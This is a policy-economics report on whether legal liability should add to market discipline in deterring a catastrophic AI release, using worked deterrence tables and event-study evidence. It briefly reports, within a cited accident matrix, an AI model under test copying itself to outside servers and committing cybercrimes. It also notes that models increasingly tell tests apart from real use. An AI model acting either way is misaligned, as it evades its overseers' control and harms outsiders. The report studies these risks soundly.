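# Whether legal liability should supplement market discipline for a single catastrophic AI deployment

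## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Two pressures give a company a financial reason to avoid hurting people. Market discipline comes from customers, investors, lenders and staff, who can take their business or labour elsewhere. Legal liability comes from courts, which can order the company to pay for harm it has caused. For most products the two work together. A manufacturer whose water heaters burst, for example, loses both sales and lawsuits. The question is whether market discipline is enough when a single release by an AI developer (the company that trains an AI model and decides whether and how to release it) could cause a catastrophe, or whether liability should supplement it.

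AI developers still face few binding safety rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of the practices legal requirements. In the United States, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects tort law to be the main way AI is governed until stronger regulation arrives. Tort law, which is largely made by judges, lets injured people sue whoever harmed them, and it already applies to AI developers. The dispute is over the terms on which developers should have to pay, and how much the prospect of paying would add to the fear of losing customers.

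### A worm and its victims

The following case adapts one from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024). A company releases a powerful general-purpose AI system without carefully checking how people might misuse it, and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the system to write a computer worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine) that he could not have written without such help. In the original, the worm does millions of dollars of damage. Suppose instead that it disables computers in hospitals and ports across the world, causing $200 billion in losses. The release is then a catastrophic deployment, which here means a release or internal use of an AI system that causes mass casualties, or losses of a billion dollars or more, in one event. California and New York have their own statutory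 definitions.

Most owners of the damaged machines never bought anything from the developer, so they have no subscription to cancel. The developer's customers and investors could leave, but the model may have served those customers well. And if the disaster puts the company out of business anyway, it loses nothing more when they leave.

Tort law does, in principle, protect strangers. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. But victims cannot collect more than the company has. The size of the disaster therefore weakens both liability and market discipline, and a fair comparison of the two should not assume that courts always collect in full.

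### Harm, expected harm and deterrence

An external harm is a cost that falls on someone other than the person or firm whose decision caused it. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, contrasts a water heater that ruptures and damages its buyer's property with a petrol tanker that explodes near other people's homes. Buyers who know that a heater is dangerous will pay less for it, so its maker has a reason to improve it even if no court would order compensation. The families living near the explosion are not the tanker firm's customers, so they can't put the same pressure on it. Harm to people who have no contract or trade with the firm that injured them is called third-party harm, and nearly all of the worm's damage is of this kind.

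Expected harm is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. In Shavell's illustration, a 10% chance of having to pay $100,000 counts as $10,000, the average payment if someone ran the same risk many times. Similarly, a 2% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe is an expected harm of $4 billion. Nobody runs such a risk often enough to observe the average, but the figure is still useful for comparing precautions that differ in cost and in how much risk they remove. The calculation also assumes that the firm is neutral towards risk. A firm that is especially averse to large losses would do more to avoid them than the expected harm suggests.

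Deterrence is the effect that the prospect of paying has on behaviour beforehand. Compensation is the money that reaches the victim afterwards. A fine that goes to the treasury deters without compensating anyone, and disaster relief from general taxation does the reverse. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) accordingly analyses incentives separately from insurance and the bearing of risk. Market discipline can only deter, since the owners of wrecked machines receive no money when customers abandon a developer. Anyone who cares mainly about compensation therefore has a reason to want liability (or a public fund) however well the market works. This report is about the harder question of whether liability is also needed for deterrence.

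A firm's care level is how cautiously it does something, and its activity level is how much of it the firm does. For a driver, care includes slowing down for curves, and activity is the number of miles driven. The distinction goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A developer's care includes testing a model and building safeguards against misuse, while its activity includes how many powerful models it releases and whether it releases a given model at all. The line between the two is not always clear. Ramakrishnan points out that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk could count as too much activity or as a lack of care in releasing models, and he finds the second description more natural.

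### The rules that courts can apply

Under a negligence rule, a party is liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by its size, L. Shavell adds that courts weigh the risk roughly against the cost of reducing it, usually guided by a sense of fairness, and reach results much like those the formula would give, although they do not actually calculate them.

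Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant was careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of harm from a neighbour's pet tiger and from rubble thrown by dynamite blasting nearby. In both cases the victim can recover even if the neighbour or the blaster took reasonable precautions. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability for a short list of activities. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, writes that courts generally require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous, and he thinks they are wrong to require that it be uncommon.

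Punitive damages are damages beyond the victim's loss that a court awards to punish or deter. The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American doctrine by legal scholars, allows them for outrageous conduct, which includes acting from an evil motive or with reckless indifference to the rights of others. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. Ramakrishnan thinks, however, that a developer would expose itself to punitive damages if it released a dangerous model and then argued that it had been unable to reduce the risk.

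### What a safety programme is worth

A numerical example from a footnote by Ramakrishnan shows how much deterrence is enough. In it, a developer can choose among three safety programmes before a release that might cause $200 billion of harm. The figures are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real model. Without a programme, the probability of the catastrophe is 2%. The total social cost in the last column is the cost of the programme plus the expected harm that remains.

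| Safety programme | Cost | Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.0 billion | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.0 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |

The comprehensive programme is the best for society because each upgrade passes Hand's test easily. The basic programme costs $10 million and removes $2 billion of expected harm. Upgrading to the advanced programme costs a further $40 million and removes another $1 billion, and upgrading from there to the comprehensive one costs a further $150 million and removes another $800 million. A court that followed the formula would treat anything less than the comprehensive programme as negligent.

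The safest option is not always the best one. In a table of the same design by Shavell, an accident would cause a loss of 100. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability of an accident from 15% to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. The extra 3 spent on high care reduces expected loss by only 2, so moderate care is best even though it allows more accidents. In the AI example, removing the last 0.1% of risk would save $200 million of expected harm, so a stricter programme that cost over $200 million more than the comprehensive one would be a waste. Activity matters too, because even with the best programme in place, the release is worth making only if its benefits to everyone exceed $400 million.

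A self-interested developer does a different sum. What counts for it is the amount at stake, meaning the most that it can lose if the catastrophe happens, from lost business, damages or both. Call this amount A, the cost of a programme C, and the probability of catastrophe under that programme p. The developer then picks the programme with the lowest value of

C + p × A.

If A is zero the developer buys no safety at all, because every programme costs money and brings it nothing. As A grows, the programmes become worth buying one after another:

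- The basic programme costs $10 million and lowers the probability by one percentage point. It pays for itself once 1% of A exceeds $10 million, which happens at $1 billion.
- Moving up to the advanced programme costs another $40 million and lowers the probability by half a percentage point. The developer gains from this once A exceeds $8 billion.
- Moving up to the comprehensive programme costs another $150 million and lowers the probability by 0.4 of a percentage point, so A has to exceed $37.5 billion.

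The developer therefore buys no programme when less than $1 billion is at stake. It buys the basic programme between $1 billion and $8 billion, the advanced one between $8 billion and $37.5 billion, and the comprehensive one above that. The total social costs and these thresholds do not appear in Ramakrishnan's footnote. They are this reference's calculations from his figures, as are the sums below, which give the developer's expected cost in millions of dollars for four amounts at stake.

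| Amount at stake | No programme | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 10 | 15 | 52.5 | 200.5 | None |
| $5 billion | 100 | 60 | 75 | 205 | Basic |
| $20 billion | 400 | 210 | 150 | 220 | Advanced |
| $50 billion | 1,000 | 510 | 300 | 250 | Comprehensive |

The $5 billion row matches the assets Ramakrishnan gives his developer. By stopping at the basic programme instead of the comprehensive one, the developer saves $145 million, but other people bear $1.8 billion more in expected harm. The developer can correctly count everything it stands to lose and still make this choice, without malice or any mistake about the risk.

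With $37.5 billion at stake, the developer makes the best choice when the harm is $200 billion only because there are just three programmes, with large gaps between them. Suppose a fourth cost $100 million more than the comprehensive programme and removed the remaining 0.1% of risk. Society would gain from it, since it would prevent $200 million of expected harm, but the developer would not buy it with less than $100 billion at stake. The more finely a developer can adjust its precautions, the more safety is lost when it faces only part of the harm.

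These calculations make three simplifications that matter later. First, they assume that the developer loses the same amount however careful it was. This fits strict liability and customers who react to the disaster itself, but under negligence a careful developer may owe nothing, which changes its calculation. Second, they leave out delay. If the comprehensive programme held up the release and the developer lost $100 million of profit to a rival, the last threshold would rise from $37.5 billion to $62.5 billion, although society as a whole might lose little when that profit moved to the rival. Third, they treat the probabilities as known. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A real developer could therefore hardly tell a 1% risk from a 0.5% one.

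Lost business and damages both count towards the amount a developer has at stake, but together they cannot exceed what the firm is worth. If a developer worth $5 billion would lose $4 billion after a catastrophe because customers and investors left, victims could recover at most $1 billion from it. The more of the firm's value market discipline already puts at risk, therefore, the less liability can add.

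## How the threat of losing customers makes firms careful

A developer's losses from a catastrophe would include future business. Economists explain the value of that business with a model of repeat sales, in which a seller gives up a quick profit so that its customers will come back. They built the model for ordinary goods whose quality buyers cannot check in advance, and safety is often such a quality.

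### The repeat-sale model

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep a promise that no court could enforce. Buyers in their model cannot fully judge a product before they pay for it. But they know who made it, tell one another when it disappoints them, and can choose another seller. The model assumes that managers care only about money. A firm that delivers less than it promised saves money once, and every buyer then avoids it.

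Suppose a product costs $100 to make carefully and $80 to make carelessly, and a firm sells one a year. If competition drives the price down to $100, a careful firm makes no profit and so loses nothing if its customers leave. It may as well make the product carelessly and keep the $20 it saves. Buyers can work this out and will offer no more than $80. Nobody then makes the careful version, even if many buyers would have paid $100 for it.

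A careful firm therefore has to earn a premium, meaning a price above the cost of careful production. Let m be the premium it earns each year and g the one-time gain from cutting corners. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. At an interest rate of 10%, δ is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The firm keeps its promise as long as

δm / (1 − δ) ≥ g.

The left side is the present value of all future premiums: δm next year, δ²m the year after, and so on. At 10% interest, this comes to ten times the annual premium. A premium of $1 a year is worth $10, which is less than the $20 the firm can gain immediately by cutting corners, so it cuts them. A premium of $5 a year is worth $50, so the firm stays careful. The two sides are equal at a premium of $2. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) shows that, in general, the premium must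 be at least the interest rate multiplied by what the firm would save by switching to the lowest quality it can sell.

Competitors do not undercut a firm that charges $102 for something that costs $100, partly because buyers would distrust a lower price, since a firm charging it would have too little to lose. New firms also have no reputation yet. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer has to sell its first careful product at the $80 price, so it loses $20, and the later premium of $2 a year is a 10% return on that investment. In the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), the premium both discourages firms from cutting quality and repays them for building a reputation. Klein and Leffler describe other investments that have the same effect, such as advertising, an expensive sign, or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. These are worth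 little to anyone else, so the firm forfeits them, like collateral, if its customers leave.

A firm that sells 10 million units a year at a premium of $5 has $500 million of future premiums to lose, which is what the market adds to the amount at stake. But in the earlier example of a developer choosing among safety programmes, $500 million was too little to make the developer buy even the basic one.

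### When buyers find out late or rarely

The case above is favourable because buyers discover poor quality within a year and react at once. Shapiro also considers buyers who are slower or less observant. His formulas give the following premiums for the same product, if carelessness still gains the firm $20 a year. The last row follows from the inequality above, with δ halved to allow for an even chance that there will be no next year.

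| Situation | Annual premium needed |
|---|---|
| Buyers discover carelessness within a year | $2 |
| Buyers discover it only after five years | $12.21 |
| Each year there is a 10% chance that buyers discover it | $20 |
| Each year there is a 1% chance that buyers discover it | $200 |
| Buyers discover it within a year, but each year the firm has a 50% chance of closing for other reasons | $24 |

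Shapiro gives safety features as an example of qualities that buyers find hard to observe even after purchase. A missing safeguard may show only in an accident, so the chance of discovering it may be no higher than the chance of an accident. If that chance is 1% a year, the firm needs a premium of $200 on a product that costs $100 to make. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that the necessary premium may exceed what the extra quality is worth to buyers, in which case firms will not supply that quality. The threat of losing customers is therefore weakest for rare accidents, unless buyers can inspect a firm's precautions some other way.

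Reputation also rewards good quality only after a delay, and Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, shows that this makes it work imperfectly. Sellers who choose their quality once and for all settle on a lower quality than they would if buyers were perfectly informed.

Law and reputation can support each other, because legal rules can reduce what a firm gains from carelessness. If a minimum standard ruled out the $80 version and the cheapest lawful one cost $90, carelessness would save only $10, and the premium needed in the first row would fall from $2 to $1. Shapiro makes this point about quality standards. It also applies to damages, since a firm that expects to pay for its carelessness gains less from it.

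### What the mechanism needs

The threat of losing customers depends on several conditions, and they hold much better for some products than for others:

- The people harmed have to be buyers, or buyers have to care enough about them to leave. Every victim in Klein and Leffler's model is a customer. Customers may also desert a firm that has hurt strangers, out of sympathy or out of fear that they will be next, but the model does not include either motive.
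- Buyers have to learn of the fault. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, expect little or no fall in sales when the harm is small or infrequent, is hard to trace to the product, appears many years later, or remains hidden.
- Buyers have to blame the right firm. If they cannot tell which firm made a bad product, Klein and Leffler point out, the whole industry loses sales and the careless firm bears only part of the cost. Buyers can also punish a firm that did nothing wrong. Audi's American sales fell by 69% in the 1980s after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly, although a later US study blamed the drivers.
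- Buyers need somewhere else to go. Customers who depend on a single supplier can punish it only by doing without the product.
- The firm has to expect further sales. Otherwise it has no future premiums to protect.

### The last-period problem

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) states that a party to any agreement without an outside enforcer leaves if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing. In the last period of a relationship, the value of continuing is zero, so any gain from stopping is enough to make a party leave.

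Suppose everyone knows the firm in the example will close after ten years. In year ten it has no later sales to lose, so it will cut corners however high the premium is. Buyers expect this and pay only $80 that year. In year nine, the firm therefore has no future premium to protect, and it will cut corners then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, a process economists call unravelling, until buyers refuse to pay for quality even in the first year.

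Klein and Leffler explain in a footnote why real markets do not usually collapse in this way. The argument requires buyers to know a date after which the firm will certainly not be producing. If they know only that firms close sooner or later, a premium can still keep most firms honest. Some buyers will get a poor product from a firm in its final period, but buying at the higher price can still be worthwhile on average. Uncertainty about the end raises the price needed to keep firms honest, as the $24 in the table shows. A manager who privately knows that the firm is about to close can also still profit from its good name by selling a poor product at the higher price.

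The prospect of losing future sales gives a firm a reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy it. But the firm cannot lose more than it is worth, however large the harm to other people, and a firm already near bankruptcy has very little to lose.

### Whether product liability is worth its cost

Polinsky and Shavell question the well-established law of product liability because firms that sell unsafe products can already lose customers. They ask how much safety liability adds to what customers and regulators already achieve. Only that extra amount counts as liability's safety benefit, and it has to be weighed against the cost of running the legal system.

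The argument that market discipline makes firms careful starts from the premise that informed buyers will pay for safety, as in Shavell's water heater example. If customers understand that a $25 guard on a chainsaw will save them $100 in accident losses, the manufacturer will fit the guard and charge for it. Volvo has charged more for its cars, apparently because of their safety. Sales can also fall sharply after an accident. Tylenol's market share dropped from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. It had recovered to only 24% after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and handed out coupons. Odwalla, a juice company, lost 90% of its sales in 1996 after contaminated products killed one person and made sixty others ill.

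Polinsky and Shavell think this pressure is greatest for widely sold products such as cars and drugs. Journalists and regulators pay attention to a fault that may affect tens of thousands of people. Large firms also have more sales to lose, and they often sell several product lines and plan to stay in business for a long time. A local manufacturer of space heaters might sell a dangerous model and get no more than a brief mention in the news. Polinsky and Shavell add that researchers had found no measurable increase in safety from product liability for the few widely sold products they had studied.

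The costs of product liability are easier to see. For each dollar that victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses, so the system's benefits must be worth more than the payments to victims just to cover those expenses. Besides safety, Polinsky and Shavell consider two benefits. Liability raises the prices of dangerous products, which helps buyers who would otherwise underestimate the risk, and it compensates victims. They think the benefit from higher prices is limited, and that compensation is partly redundant because many victims already have insurance. They therefore judge the case for product liability weak where market forces and regulation are strong, and stronger for products that are not widely sold. They want courts and legislatures to think seriously about curtailing such liability, though they do not call for immediate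 reform.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They object first to how much liability Polinsky and Shavell want to remove. American courts developed products liability, in its narrow sense, in the 1960s and 1970s as a form of liability for defective goods. Polinsky and Shavell's argument extends well beyond this to ordinary negligence and breach of warranty, so customers injured by widely sold products might have fewer rights than under *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English decision that let only a seller's direct buyers sue it for negligence.

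Goldberg and Zipursky also find Polinsky and Shavell's evidence far too weak for such a large conclusion. They say it consists mostly of anecdotes about falling sales, remarks on how much safety information consumers can find, and a short review of inconclusive studies. They argue that few bodies of law could survive if each required social-scientific proof that it deters harm. They also think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets, regulators and private health insurance too much. They admit that products liability is expensive and in some ways unpredictable, but they see these faults as reasons to reform the law rather than abolish it.

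Goldberg and Zipursky's criticism of the evidence is persuasive. A fall in sales after a notorious accident shows that buyers react to bad news, but not that firms foresaw the fall and took the right precautions beforehand. They also describe the studies as comparisons of strict liability with negligence, which cannot show what would happen if manufacturers faced neither. However, later reviews have not settled the matter in favour of liability. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012) found that the law falls short of the efficient safety that theory predicts, and warned that courts which are harsher on unfamiliar risks may discourage new products that would be safer than the old ones.

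Another part of the disagreement is about values, so better data would not resolve it. Goldberg and Zipursky start from the principle that a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker to account. Someone who accepts that principle can support products liability even if it prevents few accidents. Polinsky and Shavell say they leave fairness out of their calculation.

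### Customers and outsiders

Polinsky and Shavell limit their argument about product liability to harm that manufacturers cause their own customers. They discuss harm to other people separately, giving the examples of fishermen whose catch suffers from an oil spill and homeowners injured by an explosion at a chemical factory. They argue that the case for liability is stronger there because market forces do not penalise firms for such harm. Citing the article against making AI developers pay for third-party harm therefore misapplies it.

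Their second reason concerns prices. Someone buying a dangerous power tool has some reason to think about the danger, but someone ordering a pizza has no such reason to ask how often the delivery vans hit pedestrians. If the seller has to pay for those injuries, its pizzas become more expensive and some customers will switch to a seller with safer drivers. Liability can therefore make customers respond to harm they neither suffer nor know about.

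Polinsky and Shavell still do not claim that liability to strangers is always worth having. They say in a footnote that the other considerations are much the same as for customers: regulation tends to improve safety, compensation is a weak justification for liability, and lawsuits are expensive. They also simplify by assuming that the market does not penalize firms for harming strangers. Some customers and investors may react to such harm, but how strongly would have to be measured.

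*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the distinction to AI. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sorts accidents by whether the victims are customers and by the accidents' size and frequency. The table below is a shortened version of what he calls an accident matrix.

| | Product accident (victims are customers) | Non-product accident (victims are outsiders) |
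|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A power tool without certain safety features hurts its user. A consumer suffers minor harm after taking an AI model's faulty advice. | A waste facility regularly leaks small amounts of toxins. An AI model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material. |
| Large, infrequent and acute (over $100 million) | A manufacturing defect causes a fatal plane crash. An AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a core technology platform. | A nuclear power plant suffers a core meltdown. An AI model under test copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes. |

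The $100 million threshold is lower than the $1 billion that defines a catastrophic deployment in this report, but the bottom row applies under either threshold. Trout leaves out small, rare accidents because they matter least. He also leaves out frequent disasters, reasoning that repeated catastrophes would probably drive away investment and force a sharp reduction in activity.

Trout reviews the theoretical literature and concludes that liability matters less for product accidents than for non-product accidents, because market pressure already encourages firms to make their products safe. But he finds many cases in which market pressure does not produce the right level of care. Care tends to be too low when consumers cannot see how safe a product is. Firms selling close substitutes may compete so hard on safety that they spend too much on it, while firms with few close rivals may behave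 more like monopolists and spend too little. Reputation can make up for missing information, but it works less well as competition increases. Some liability therefore usually helps, even when all the victims are customers. These conclusions come largely from theory, and Trout does not try to estimate the size of the effects.

The worm that disabled hospitals and ports does not fit the matrix perfectly, because Trout limits the matrix to accidents and a criminal wrote the worm on purpose. But the owners of the damaged machines have the same relation to the developer as people living near a nuclear plant have to its operator, so the harm to them belongs in the bottom right of the matrix.

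Many accidents would hurt both customers and outsiders. In Trout's example of the coding agent, the platform that used the agent is a customer and can switch to another developer. People who relied on the platform have no contract with the developer. They can complain to the platform or leave it, and the platform may pass some of that pressure on, but whether it switches developers will depend on its own losses. If the platform lost $50 million and its users lost $5 billion, the developer would mainly face pressure from the party that suffered about 1% of the harm.

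## What has been measured: market losses after fraud, accidents and harm to outsiders

If customers and investors mostly ignore harm to strangers, a firm that causes such harm should lose little more than it expects to pay in fines, damages and repairs. Economists have tested this since the 1980s by measuring how share prices change when bad news comes out. Their results fit the prediction fairly well for pollution and financial misconduct, but nearly all the harms they studied were far smaller than a catastrophe.

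### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a firm's share price moves on a piece of news, after allowing for movements in the whole market. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, use a standard version. They compare each firm's daily returns with the market's over 260 days before the news, which gives them two numbers: α, the firm's usual return when the market is flat, and β, how strongly the firm moves with the market. The abnormal return on a given day is then

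AR = R − (α + β × M),

where R is the firm's actual return and M is the market's. They add up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after it, in case the news leaked early or traders were slow to react.

Suppose a firm is worth $10 billion, with an α of zero and a β of 1.2. A newspaper reveals the firm's misconduct on a day when the market falls by 1%, and the firm's shares fall by 4.2%. The market accounts for 1.2 points of this, so the abnormal return is −3%, a loss of $300 million. If fines, damages and repairs will cost $100 million, the other $200 million is the reputational penalty, the value lost because people will deal with the firm less or on worse terms.

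Researchers calculate the $200 million by subtracting every other loss from the total, so any mistake in the other figures carries over into it. If investors feared $250 million of legal costs and the firm eventually paid $100 million, a researcher who subtracts the actual payment will report a reputational penalty of $200 million when the true one was $50 million. Part of the remainder may also be profit from the misconduct that the firm now has to give up. American cases often become public in stages over several years, from the first rumour to the last lawsuit, so the share price may already reflect much of the bad news by the time of the official announcement.

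Share prices cannot fall below zero, so they cannot reflect any harm from a disaster beyond the total value of the firm's shares. The method also works only for firms whose shares trade on an exchange.

### Fraud against customers and investors

*The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993), the best-known estimate for fraud, compares the fall in share prices after the first press reports of fraud against private parties with the penalties that followed. The average loss was $60.8 million, according to a summary from the University of Washington, where Karpoff worked. Fines, restitution and other legal costs made up 5.5% of that, about $3.3 million. Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs.

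Estimating the reputational loss from accounting fraud requires one more subtraction, because false accounts inflate the share price before the fraud is discovered. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) made this correction in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, a study of 585 firms. Of every $100 that shareholders lost, about $25 was value that the false accounts had created, about $9 was expected legal penalties, and about $67 was lost reputation. Counting the $25 as lost reputation would have overstated the reputational penalty by more than a third. Even after the correction, the reputational penalty was over 7.5 times the legal penalty.

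Share prices show only what investors expect customers to do, but research on customers themselves supports the same conclusion. CFA Institute's *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014) summarises research finding that firms that committed fraud sold less and spent more on selling, which cost them substantially more than the direct fines from federal investigations.

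These averages probably overstate the losses that follow a typical dispute. Armour and colleagues cite a study by Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) that found smaller reputational losses in a large sample of corporate lawsuits. They suggest that the sample included less serious cases, which involved no class action or regulator.

### Crashes and recalls

Airline crashes are a closer match for an AI accident, since nobody intends them. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mitchell and Maloney found that airlines lost significant share value after crashes that were their fault, such as those due to pilot error, but not after other crashes. Higher insurance premiums explained part of the loss, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to damage to the airline's reputation.

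Passengers' doubts about the airline explain this difference better than horror at the deaths does, because a crash is horrifying whoever is to blame. Pilot error gives future passengers a reason to doubt the airline's training, while a crash the airline could not have prevented does not. On this reading, customers respond to what an accident reveals about the service they are buying.

The evidence on recalls is more disputed. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), Jarrell and Peltzman found that shareholders of car and drug companies lost far more than it cost to repair or destroy the recalled products, and that competitors lost value too. Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of a significant loss. The drug results don't depend on the car data, but the argument should not rely heavily on a finding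 that weakened so much when re-examined.

### Pollution and bribery

Pollution usually harms third parties. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, give the example of an electroplating company whose toxic waste hurts fishermen downstream without making the plating any worse.

Karpoff and colleagues also give reasons a polluter might still lose business. Neighbours may oppose a new plant if the waste company has broken the rules before. Customers may boycott a polluter, and if a firm is caught falsifying its discharge records, they may wonder what else it has falsified. Measurement is needed to show whether these reactions have much effect.

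In a working paper, Karpoff and colleagues examined 283 environmental violations that the *Wall Street Journal* reported between 1980 and 1991. One was the 1986 rupture of a Kerr-McGee storage tank, which spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma. Shares fell by an abnormal 1.58% on average when the first report contained an allegation, and by 1.92% when it announced a charge or lawsuit. On average, these losses were no larger than the legal penalties, so Karpoff and colleagues concluded that the reputational penalty was negligible.

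Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly published a larger study in 2005, with 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of it, gives these results:

- Shares fell by 1.69% on average after a first report of allegations and by 1.58% after an announcement of formal charges.
- For the 148 cases with data on penalties, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million. The average bill for compliance or clean-up was $93.6 million.
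- In those cases, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the firm's market value, while the average fall in share value was only 0.62%.
- After excluding cases that first came to light at settlement, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly attributed about 20.5% of the fall to reputation. They could not distinguish this part statistically from zero.

One likely reason shareholders lost less than the firms had to pay is that investors had expected some of the cost before the newspaper report and had already marked the shares down. The estimate of 20.5% is therefore more informative than the simple comparison, and it is consistent with a modest reputational penalty. Share values also fell more when the eventual fine or damage award was larger, and the falls did not depend on the type of harm, which suggests that investors were mainly estimating the legal bill.

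*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the 2005 result and then repeated the analysis on more recent violations. Share values fell less than before, and the average reputational penalty was again insignificant, although social media and investors who screen companies for environmental damage might have been expected to increase it. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the firms' market values. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check of the first.

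Jones and Rubin (2001), in *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms*, designed a more direct test. They studied 73 harmful environmental events at electric power and oil companies between 1970 and 1992, chosen as events that would make a firm unpopular without lowering the quality of its products or breaking its understandings with workers and suppliers. They found no significant market response. But most American households at the time could not choose their electricity supplier, so part of this result may be due to angry customers being unable to switch.

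A company that bribes a foreign official to win a contract harms its competitors and the official's country, but usually not its own customers or shareholders. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, studied companies that American authorities pursued for such bribes. The average reputational loss was negligible, and the projects won with bribes did not lose money on average, even after the penalties. Companies that also faced charges of financial fraud suffered large reputational losses, and their projects lost money overall. Those companies may also have been worse run, so the fraud charges may not explain the whole difference, but the results fit the idea that investors punish harm to themselves much more than harm to strangers.

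### The British evidence

Armour and colleagues avoided the problem of news arriving in stages. Between 2001 and early 2011, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) and the London Stock Exchange normally kept investigations secret until they had decided on a penalty, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. Private lawsuits rarely followed, so investors did not have to guess at future damages.

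Armour and colleagues began with 341 cases, of which only 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They removed 28 of these because news had come out early, 7 because the compensation was unknown, and 8 because they coincided with a change of ownership or other important news. Of the 40 remaining cases, 26 involved harm to customers or investors, such as the sale of unsuitable mortgage products, and 14 involved harm to outsiders. The table gives the average results as percentages of each firm's market value.

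| | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0 |
| Change left after subtracting payments | −2.31 | +0.43 |

The small gains in the second column are not statistically significant. Fines cannot explain the contrast, since they were higher on average when outsiders were the victims. The contrast also remains when Armour and colleagues put doubtful cases back in, which brings the sample to 80 cases and the changes in share value to −1.32% and +0.12%. However, the gap in reputational losses shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 after they controlled for the size of the payment, the size and type of firm, and whether the case came after the start of the financial crisis.

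They also checked whether the losses might simply be profits firms had to give up. If so, the losses should have been larger for clearly profitable misconduct, such as mis-selling, than for misconduct that was not clearly profitable, such as late orders or careless handling of customer data. They found no significant difference.

Armour and colleagues describe reputational losses as nearly nine times the size of fines, but that ratio leaves out compensation. Across all 40 cases, the average reputational loss was 1.41% of market value, about five times the 0.27% paid in fines and compensation combined.

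If the developer choosing among safety programmes in the earlier example were worth $500 billion and expected reputational damage to cost it 2.31% of that, or $11.6 billion, it would buy the advanced programme. If it expected no reputational loss because all the victims were outsiders, it would buy no programme unless it feared legal costs. For a developer worth $5 billion, even a 2.31% loss would be only $116 million, too little to justify the basic programme.

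The figure for outsiders is much less certain than the one for customers. A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported statistics runs from an average loss in share value of about 2.1% to an average gain of about 2.6%, so the fourteen cases cannot rule out a moderate penalty. The harms to outsiders were also relatively mild. Seven cases were failures to report transactions properly and four were breaches of rules against money laundering. A bank's customers are unlikely to leave in large numbers because it filed faulty reports, so these cases are weak evidence of how customers would respond to mass deaths.

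The pollution studies are also weak evidence about severe harm. The median fine or damage award in the 1999 working paper was only $600,000. Customers who ignore a typical chemical discharge might still abandon a company that had poisoned a city, out of disgust or because they expected the government to close it. Researchers can study harm on this scale only through single disasters, each of which has peculiarities that a large sample would average out.

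### Two large disasters

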